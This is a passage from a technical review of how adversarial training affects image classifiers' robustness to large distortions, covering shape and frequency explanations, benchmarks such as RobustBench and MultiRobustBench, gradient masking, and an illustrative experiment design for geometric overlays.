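Whether shape reliance causes the robustness is much less certain. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that increased shape bias by suppressing texture in the training images and found no clear causal link. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. Neither shape bias nor a preference for low or high frequencies was enough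 to predict how well a model handled corruptions, drawings and attacks together. Adversarially trained models often followed a different trend from the others, so a correlation found in one group may not hold in the other.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested the idea directly on CIFAR-10. It altered images so that one convolutional network still classified them correctly while the texture disappeared and many of the edges remained. If shape reliance helps, a ViT should classify these images better than a second convolutional network does. But the ViT did worse, keeping a share of its clean accuracy that was 8 to 11 percentage points lower at all but the smallest distortions. The comparison may favour the second convolutional network, because it probably uses features similar to those of the network used to alter the images.

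The original claim about texture is also disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from images instead of setting them against each other. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (small pieces of outline), and that modern training and architectures such as ConvNeXt and ViT reduce this reliance. According to *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), standard ViTs favour shape over texture more than ConvNeXts do.

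### When the distortion itself consists of shapes

Relying on shape could help or hurt a model under a geometric mask. A half-transparent mask changes the colour and texture of everything beneath it but leaves the object's outline visible, which should favour a model that uses outlines. But the mask also adds strong outlines of its own. Chen and colleagues' tests remove texture or scramble the picture, and none of them lays a second set of objects over the first.

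Whether robustness carries over may depend on whether the network uses local or overall shape. A network that recognises a bird from short curves could easily confuse them with the edges of circles, but one that follows the whole outline might still recognise the bird. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives some reason to expect that transformers can follow whole outlines, since several recent ones still separated objects from their background internally after the researchers replaced the textures at random. Those models were not trained for robustness, though, and separating a figure from its background doesn't determine which figure to name when a bird and twelve hexagons overlap.

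On ImageNet-UA, ℓ∞-trained models did well on overlaid wood rings but badly on coloured polygons. It is conjecture that shape reliance explains either result.

### Invariance inside and outside the norm ball

A model trained at too large a radius can ignore changes that alter the meaning, as Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits. They illustrate why with a simple problem in which the true label depends on a feature whose value is +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, whose value is +1 or −1, happens to match the label in most of the training data. An attacker who can change each value by 0.99 can reverse the first feature but not the second. Training at that radius therefore pushes the model to rely on the second feature, although it has little to do with the true label outside the dataset. Similarly, the number of bright pixels in a handwritten digit helps to identify an 8 and survives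 large ℓ∞ changes, but doesn't determine whether the digit is an 8.

In their digit experiments, this insensitivity to meaningful edits also extended beyond the training radius, while robustness mostly did not. A network trained at a radius of 0.3 had very little robustness at 0.4, but one trained at 0.2 was worse than an undefended network at noticing meaningful edits of 0.3 or more. Adding small rotations and shifts to training made networks agree with people more often, though those trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

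At the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255, few changes inside the ball alter an image's meaning, so this kind of error is unlikely to explain failures under fog or rotation. Tramèr and colleagues cite a picture of a cat that came to look like a shower curtain at 16/255, but they did not test ImageNet models. Large distortions fall outside the ball, where the training objective places no requirement on the model, so its behavior there depends on which features it learned.

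Insensitivity to changes inside the ball could still hurt accuracy outside it in another way. Suppose a useful detail differs from its surroundings by 16 brightness levels. Reducing the contrast to a quarter leaves a difference of four levels, which is small enough for an attacker to hide during training, so the model may have learned to ignore differences of that size. Dense fog and half-opaque masks also reduce contrast. This is a conjecture, but it fits the poor results on contrast-reduced images that Gavrikov and Keuper cite for adversarially trained models. If it is right, these models should also do badly on dense, opaque masks.

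### Weight sparsity in transformers

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023), Liu, Tang and colleagues studied whether architecture helps explain why robustness carries over. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 to resist ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, then attacked them with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes. Transformers often did better against the ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, which they had not seen in training. The researchers attribute this to sparse weights, meaning that many weights are close to zero.

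Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. A family that fits random labels easily can also memorise its training data, so a lower value gives a better guarantee on new images. For a linear classifier under attack, they cite the bound

R_attacked ≤ R_ordinary + εΘ · d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

where ε is the attack radius, Θ is the limit on the ℓp norm of the weights, d is the number of values in an image and n is the number of training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With an ℓ2 limit on the weights (p = 2), the factor d^(1 − 1/p) is √3,072, or about 55. With an ℓ1 limit (p = 1), it is 1. An ℓ1 limit also tends to make weights sparse, so Liu, Tang and colleagues infer that sparse weights improve robustness on new data. They extend the bound to a simplified transformer block and find that attention layers have the sparsest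 weights in one mixed architecture.

The argument has a gap because the bound concerns new images under the same kind of attack as in training, whereas the transformers' advantage appears under different attacks. Under the ℓ∞ attack used in training, the convolutional networks were usually more robust.

The table shows the eight architectures whose weights were plotted. Sparsity is the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest weight. The other columns are percentages. "All three" counts an image as correct only if the model resists every attack.

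| Architecture | Sparsity | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | All three | Random corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.65 | 46.0 | 39.3 | 29.2 | 71.9 |
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 0.63 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 33.5 | 69.1 |
| CoAtNet (mixed) | 0.41 | 48.3 | 42.3 | 32.2 | 70.3 |
| CvT (mixed) | 0.21 | 41.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 66.3 |
| ResNet | 0.15 | 54.2 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 79.2 |
| DenseNet | 0.13 | 53.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 74.6 |
| VGG | 0.12 | 50.9 | 31.5 | 25.3 | 75.9 |
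| WideResNet | 0.11 | 55.2 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 81.5 |

The three sparsest models do best across the attacks, but the pattern does not hold for the other models. CvT is sparser than any of the convolutional networks but has the lowest score, and ResNet, the sparsest convolutional network, does worst among them. Penalising the ℓ1 norm of a ResNet's weights to make it sparser added only about two points.

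On ImageNet, the gap in robustness shrinks along with the gap in sparsity, as the explanation predicts, but the evidence comes from one pair of models and doesn't include a ConvNeXt. An adversarially trained ViT kept 24.8% accuracy across the three attacks and a ResNet kept 20.1%, a much smaller gap than on CIFAR-10. Their sparsities were also closer, at 0.95 and 0.92. Adding a ConvStem changes a small ConvNeXt's ℓ2 accuracy by about ten points with almost no extra parameters, which the sparsity of the whole network can hardly explain.

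Patch size may be another reason. When Liu, Tang and colleagues reduced PVTv2's patch size from four pixels to one, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 54.6% under the ℓ∞ attack but fell from 46.1% to 24.8% under the ℓ1 attack. They suggest that small patches make a transformer process images more locally, like a convolutional network, and let it fit the texture of the training attack too closely.

Neither explanation extends to large distortions, because the convolutional networks in the table did better than the transformers on random corruptions.

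### Inside a fine-tuned transformer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* examines what changes inside a ViT-B/16, though its training used fixed blur or noise rather than adversarial attacks. Fine-tuning on the heaviest blur raised accuracy on new images with that blur from 64.9% to 75.3%, but barely affected accuracy on noisy images. Fine-tuning on noise likewise barely improved accuracy on blurred images.

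The study classifies blur as a low-frequency corruption and noise as a high-frequency one, so it presents the ViT result as a lack of transfer between frequencies. Yin and colleagues classify many blurs as high-frequency because blurring removes fine detail but keeps broad patterns. Under their classification, training on noise should help with blur, as it did for their convolutional networks. The ViT result is therefore evidence against the frequency explanation, although the fine-tuning was short and used only 10,000 images.

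To see when the model reaches its answer, the researchers applied its final classifier to the output of each layer. After fine-tuning, the correct class appeared at an earlier layer, and this shift was clearer for blur than for noise. They also trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into separate features, and compared the features of each image with those of its corrupted copy. The similarity was almost the same before and after fine-tuning, so the model may have learned to use damaged features better rather than repair them. But this comparison covered only the features of individual patches. The classifier reads a separate classification token, and the comparison could have missed a repair there.

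Chen and colleagues examined adversarially trained networks. The first-layer filters of their AlexNet became smoother, and its first-layer output hardly changed when they added Gaussian noise. Smoother filters are therefore a plausible mechanism for the frequency account of robustness to noise. Average smoothness across layers rose in AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not in ResNet-50, so the mechanism may not be general.

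### Which explanation fits which distortion

| Distortion | Usual effect of norm-bounded training | Best explanation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Helps | Less reliance on high frequencies | Good for small convolutional networks, untested for ConvNeXt and ViT |
| Fog | Hurts | More reliance on low frequencies | Moderate, since training on fog-like noise also hurt |
| Drawings, missing texture | Often helps | Reliance on shape | Moderate, with no proof of cause |
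| Rotation | Little change | Training sets no requirement outside the norm ball | Consistent, but it would fit almost any result |
| Whole-image hue shifts | Hurts | None | Unexplained |
| Geometric masks | Unknown | Lost contrast, competing outlines | Conjecture |

Hue shifts are the hardest case for the shape account. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50s that Hsiung and colleagues tested did worse than a standard one under hue changes alone, though lower clean accuracy accounts for much of that gap. A model that relies on shape should handle hue shifts well, because they leave outlines in place. Chen and colleagues also found that the edge detectors in their adversarially trained AlexNet were often black and white, while the standard network's were colourful, which should make colour matter less. The shape account doesn't explain why the expected advantage failed to appear.

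## Which benchmarks exist, and how should a robustified model be tested on large distortions?

None of the main benchmarks combines large distortions, matched pairs of transformers or ConvNeXts, and human checks on the labels. The table includes *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a leaderboard for comparing defences across many attacks. The table's last row is the test suite that Zimmerli and colleagues ran on 36 standard models.

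| Benchmark | What it distorts | Worst or average case | Human check on labels | Transformers and ConvNeXts scored | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, norm-bounded lists | Pixel values, by up to 4/255 on ImageNet | Worst | None, since the radius is small | ℓ∞-trained ViT, Swin, XCiT, ConvNeXt | Large distortions, matched baselines |
| RobustBench, corruption lists | Noise, blur, weather, digital effects | Average | None reported | DeiT | ConvNeXts, ℓ∞-trained transformers |
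| MultiRobustBench | Pixel norms, warps, colours, JPEG codes | Worst | None reported | None | ImageNet; fog, snow and overlays in its rankings |
| ImageNet-UA (2023) | Warps, snow, textures, polygons, JPEG codes | Worst | Yes, at medium strength | ℓ∞-trained ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, several standard models | Fog in its score, matched pairs |
| CAR-BEN | Hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation, ℓ∞ | Worst | None reported | None in the main comparison | Overlays, weather |
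| ARES, shifted sets | Corruptions, drawings, restyled and unusual photographs | Average | Varies by set | Standard and ℓ∞-trained pairs | Overlays, scores for each corruption |
| OODRobustBench | Shifted images, then a norm-bounded attack | Both | None reported | ViT among others | Overlays, 3D corruptions |
| LAION-C | Distortions designed to be rare on the web | Average | People took the same test | Large web-trained models | Searched distortions |
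| Geometric masks and five other categories | Overlays, colours, backgrounds, corruptions, renditions | Average | Six people, one mask | Standard ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt | Adversarially trained models, searched masks |

### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks models under one fixed attack, so its maintainers try to exclude models on which that attack would give a misleading score. A model must meet three conditions:

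- Its output generally has non-zero gradients with respect to the pixels.
- It gives the same output every time it receives the same image.
- It runs no optimisation while classifying an image.

According to *RobustBench*, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust. The self-ensemble of Fort and Lakshminarayanan adds random noise to each image, so it would not qualify. Entrants must also have a public paper and share their weights with the maintainers, who run the evaluation themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without its weights but mark the result as unverified.

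AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and differ in their loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The fourth, Square, searches at random and uses no gradients.

Square doesn't use gradients, so it should rarely beat attacks that do. If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, AutoAttack warns that the result may be unreliable. The maintainers added this warning after testing a defence with a claimed accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.5%, and repeating Square from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.4%.

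The main limitation for large distortions is that the attacks are small. *RobustBench* acknowledges that resistance to them is necessary but not sufficient, and in 2021 its makers proposed further lists for optimised corruptions and unseen attacks. According to its package documentation on PyPI in May 2026, *RobustBench* still accepted claims only for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an earlier criticism that AutoAttack is sensitive to image resolution and that its changes to images are easy to detect.

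The ImageNet lists also make it hard to isolate the effect of adversarial training. In the PyPI copy, the only standard model on the ℓ∞ list is a ResNet-50, which can't serve as a baseline for a ConvNeXt-L. Only one of the twelve models on the corruption list, a WideResNet-50-2, was trained against ℓ∞ changes.

### MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench tests models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 in all. The nine are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, two attacks on JPEG codes, two that warp the image (StAdv and Elastic), ReColor, and an attack bounded by LPIPS distance. The benchmark covers only CIFAR-10 because running so many attacks on large models and ImageNet would take too much computation.

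Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compare each model with one trained on the attack in question. For an attack P at one strength, the competitiveness ratio of a model h is

CR(h, P) = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc\*(P)

where acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. The ideal acc\* would be the best accuracy that any model could reach. Dai and colleagues approximate it with the average accuracy of three ResNet-18s trained on P. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over all the attacks and clean images, and the other by their lowest ratio.

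The average ratio gives every strength equal weight, so heavy distortions influence it more than they influence UAR, the score used by the 2019 ImageNet-UA benchmark. A model that fails completely at the two largest of the six JPEG strengths can still have a UAR of 90, but its average ratio would be about 67 and its lowest ratio 0. However, the ratio becomes unstable when even the specialised defence almost always fails. At the largest JPEG strength, the specialised ResNet-50 had 1.1% accuracy, so a model with 2.2% accuracy would get a ratio of 200.

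Among the 16 models, the highest average ratio was 67.8, and the highest ratio any model reached on its worst attack was 3.3. Because acc\* cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.3 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, while guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Dai and colleagues therefore conclude that every defence does worse than random guessing in the worst case. The model with the ratio of 3.3 used their earlier variation penalty with LPIPS training and had only 72.5% clean accuracy.

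This result shows that a model with a good average can still fail completely against one attack, but it is weaker evidence about large distortions. Each model's worst attack is one of 180, and it is often near the top of its strength range, where the distortion may no longer preserve the image's meaning. The ℓ∞ range, for example, ends at 0.1, and Sharif and colleagues had found that changes of that size led many people to label small photographs differently. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, still ranks worst-case robustness to several attacks first among five research gaps, but it relies on the same benchmark for this point.

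Among the separate attacks, warping was the hardest to resist, with best average ratios of 38.5 for Elastic and 50.4 for StAdv. A model trained only against ℓ∞ changes had the best Elastic result. Longer LPIPS training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst one, mainly because of Elastic. Adding a million synthetic training images also raised the average but left the worst about the same. In these tests, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, so the usual benefit of larger models under norm-bounded attacks may not extend to unseen attacks.

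Dai and colleagues criticise CAR-BEN because its rotations and whole-image colour changes are weaker attacks than StAdv and ReColor. But their own versions of these changes rely on PGD, which missed many harmful rotations in tests by Engstrom and colleagues. The changes may therefore seem weaker partly because of the search method.

The leaderboard also lists a stability constant, which measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. According to the MultiRobustBench website, the constant should be compared only between defences trained on the same threat model.

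### Errors that spoil a comparison

A robustified model and its baseline can differ in size, data and training recipe as well as in adversarial training. Baselines with the same architecture can also differ in accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 has about 76.5% clean accuracy in RobustBench and 80.0% in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests. Comparing an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with each of these would give two different estimates of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

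Reporting only the drop in accuracy can also mislead, as with the XCiT-S results on drawings. On the ImageNet-C list in *RobustBench*, the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-50-2 loses fewer percentage points of accuracy than the standard ResNet-50 (32.6 against 37.2) but is less accurate on the corrupted images (36.1% against 39.5%).

Testing at one severity can also reverse a ranking. These are Zimmerli and colleagues' attack success rates (%) on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

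| Model | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 7.1 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 33.0 | 50.1 | 25.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 8.2 | 13.4 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 35.5 | 19.9 |

ViT-B/16 looks slightly more robust at the mildest severity, but ConvNeXt-L leads by almost 15 points at the harshest. Testing on only one corruption can be as misleading as testing at only one severity. Under the heaviest fog on CIFAR-10, a standard network in the RobustBench documentation has 74.4% accuracy, while three ℓ∞-trained networks have between 22.0% and 38.8%. But averaged over all corruptions and severities, three other ℓ∞-trained networks score between 76.8% and 82.8%, compared with 73.5% for the standard one.

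If people cannot recognize what an image shows after a distortion, a model's poor performance on that distortion is not evidence about its meaning-preserving robustness. The competitiveness ratio only partly corrects for this problem, because a network trained on the distortion may rely on statistical patterns that people do not see.

A model can also look more generally robust than it is if its training data contain the test distortion. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, for example, found that training on stronger blur raised accuracy on new blurred images more. MultiRobustBench reports this overlap as the share of its attacks that each model saw in training. The share is 11.6% for LPIPS-trained models, counting clean images and all 20 LPIPS strengths. This probably understates the overlap, because it leaves out the warps and colour changes that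 LPIPS training also covers.

### Gradient masking

A white-box attack can fail because it estimates the gradient poorly, even when many harmful changes exist. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) calls this gradient masking and warns that it makes models look more robust than they are. In its tests on ballot images, some networks were so confident that numerical rounding turned their gradients into zeros, which left the attack with no direction to follow.

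Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced strong gradient masking with ordinary components. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier and adversarially trained only the denoiser, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The denoiser barely changed the images, so clean accuracy stayed about the same.

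The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ViT on 200 ImageNet images at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, with 99% confidence intervals where they can be computed.

| Attack on the ViT with the denoiser | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82 ± 8 |
| PGD with 50 steps | 79 ± 8 |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 48 ± 9 |
| Square alone | 21 ± 8 |
| PGD that skips the denoiser when computing gradients | 0 |

The last attack is adaptive, meaning its designers used their knowledge of this defence. The denoiser returns almost the same image it receives, so the attacker can take the gradient of the classifier alone and test each change on the whole model. This attack broke the defence on every image.

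The Square attack exposes much of the weakness when the model isn't randomised. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models and picked one at random each time the attacker asked for a prediction or gradient. On ImageNet, the best of these ensembles kept 63 ± 9% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models with Square added, compared with 59.6% for the best RobustBench model in their comparison. The adaptive attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 0%.

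Adversarially training the classifiers made the CIFAR-10 evaluation even more misleading. An ensemble whose classifiers were trained at a radius of 2/255 kept 90.8 ± 2.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 18.2 ± 3.6% under an adaptive attack that prepared its images on the classifiers without their denoisers. The RobustBench rules would exclude these ensembles because they are randomized. The rules would admit the single models, but the success of the Square attack should trigger the warning.

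Boytsov and colleagues found three signs of masking that also apply to tests of warps or snow. First, accuracy fell slowly as the attack radius grew, and did not reach zero even when the attack could change every pixel to any value. Second, attacks that didn't use gradients succeeded more often than attacks that did, while the opposite was true for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Third, attacks that bypassed the suspicious component succeeded.

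Gradient masking could be worse for large distortions. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested classifiers that first compress and rebuild each image. At a radius of 16/255, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes beat one with the true gradients, and the researchers suggest that true gradients are less useful on images far from the training data. Masks fixed in advance avoid this problem because they don't use gradients, but a claim about optimised overlays needs at least one gradient-free search.

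### Worked example: does an ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt resist overlays?

A useful experiment would compare an ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt with its matched baseline on overlays that people can read. The design choices and results in the rest of this example are illustrative.

The test should compare three ConvNeXt-Bs trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 with three baselines trained without an attack. Both groups should have the same first layers, starting weights, data, augmentation, image size and number of epochs. Matching the augmentation matters because CutMix and Random Erasing could otherwise explain an advantage on overlays. Training three of each shows how much results vary between networks trained in the same way.

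A seventh model, a copy of one baseline fine-tuned on masks, would show how much accuracy training on overlays can recover.

Researchers should use masks made of red and blue triangles and squares to fine-tune the seventh model, fix errors in the code and choose between checkpoints. They should keep green and purple hexagons and circles for the final test. Two further tests, one with new shapes in the old colours and one with old shapes in the new colours, would show whether new shapes or new colours cause more errors.

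The experiment can use 50 ImageNet classes that people can easily tell apart. The validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so 10 per class (500 in total) can go to a pilot study and the other 40 (2,000 in total) to the final test. People and models choose from the same 50 labels.

In the pilot, researchers should show people each of the four final masks at five opacities and collect 400 answers for each combination, without showing anyone the same photograph twice. At 90% accuracy, 400 independent answers give a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points. For each mask, researchers should then choose the opacities at which people score about 95%, 90% and 80%. For example, people might score 90% with circles at 40% opacity and with hexagons at 50%. Matching the masks by human accuracy instead of opacity makes them equally difficult for people.

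A mask with seven shapes per row repeats every 32 pixels on a 224×224 image. Moving it in steps of four pixels gives eight horizontal and eight vertical positions, or 64 placements. The average-case test should use one random placement per photograph, the same for every model. The worst-case test should use all 64 and count a photograph as correct only if the model labels every version correctly.

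This exhaustive search needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot hide an error among the 64 placements. With four masks and three opacities, it takes 1,536,000 predictions per model, about as many as 31 passes through the ImageNet validation set. Attacks that also change the colours of individual shapes would need a separate search.

The search may also find the one placement that covers a bird's head. People should therefore label a sample of the images that each model misclassified. If they recognise only 85% of them, up to 15% of the counted errors may come from distortions that made the image unrecognisable.

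Both models label the same photographs, so the sample-size calculation should use the photographs that only one model labels correctly. Suppose the results for one ℓ∞-trained model and its baseline at medium opacity are as follows.

| Share of photographs | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-trained model right | 52% | 16% |
| ℓ∞-trained model wrong | 10% | 22% |

The accuracies are 68% and 62%, a difference of six points. If b is the share that only the ℓ∞-trained model gets right, c the share that only the baseline gets right, and n the number of photographs, the approximate 95% margin is

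1.96 × √([b + c − (b − c)²] / n)

With b = 0.16, c = 0.10 and n = 2,000, the margin of error is 2.2 points, so the interval around the six-point difference runs from 3.8 to 8.2. With 200 photographs, it would run from −1.0 to 13.0, so the same difference would not show which model is better.

**Results for and against**

Before the final test, the researchers should choose one comparison to decide the outcome, such as the average over the four new masks at medium opacity, so that they can't pick the most favourable of many combinations afterwards. Each cell below gives the ℓ∞-trained model's accuracy first, then the baseline's, in per cent.

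| Clean | Random placement | Worst of 64 placements | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 96 | 68 / 62 | 45 / 30 | ℓ∞ training helps against overlays, with or without an attacker |
| 90 / 96 | 55 / 62 | 40 / 30 | It helps against a searching attacker but hurts on random overlays |
| 90 / 96 | 58 / 62 | 26 / 30 | It hurts in both tests |
| 90 / 96 | 63 / 62 | 31 / 30 | Any benefit is probably too small to matter |

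The third result would count against ℓ∞ training even though the ℓ∞-trained model loses fewer points than the baseline under random placement (32 versus 34). In the fourth, the one-point lead under random placement would have a margin of 2.2 points either way, so a benefit above about three points would be unlikely.

These margins account only for uncertainty from the choice of photographs. If the ℓ∞-trained model did better in one pair of training runs and worse in the other two, the experiment would not support a general benefit from ℓ∞ training, however many photographs it used.
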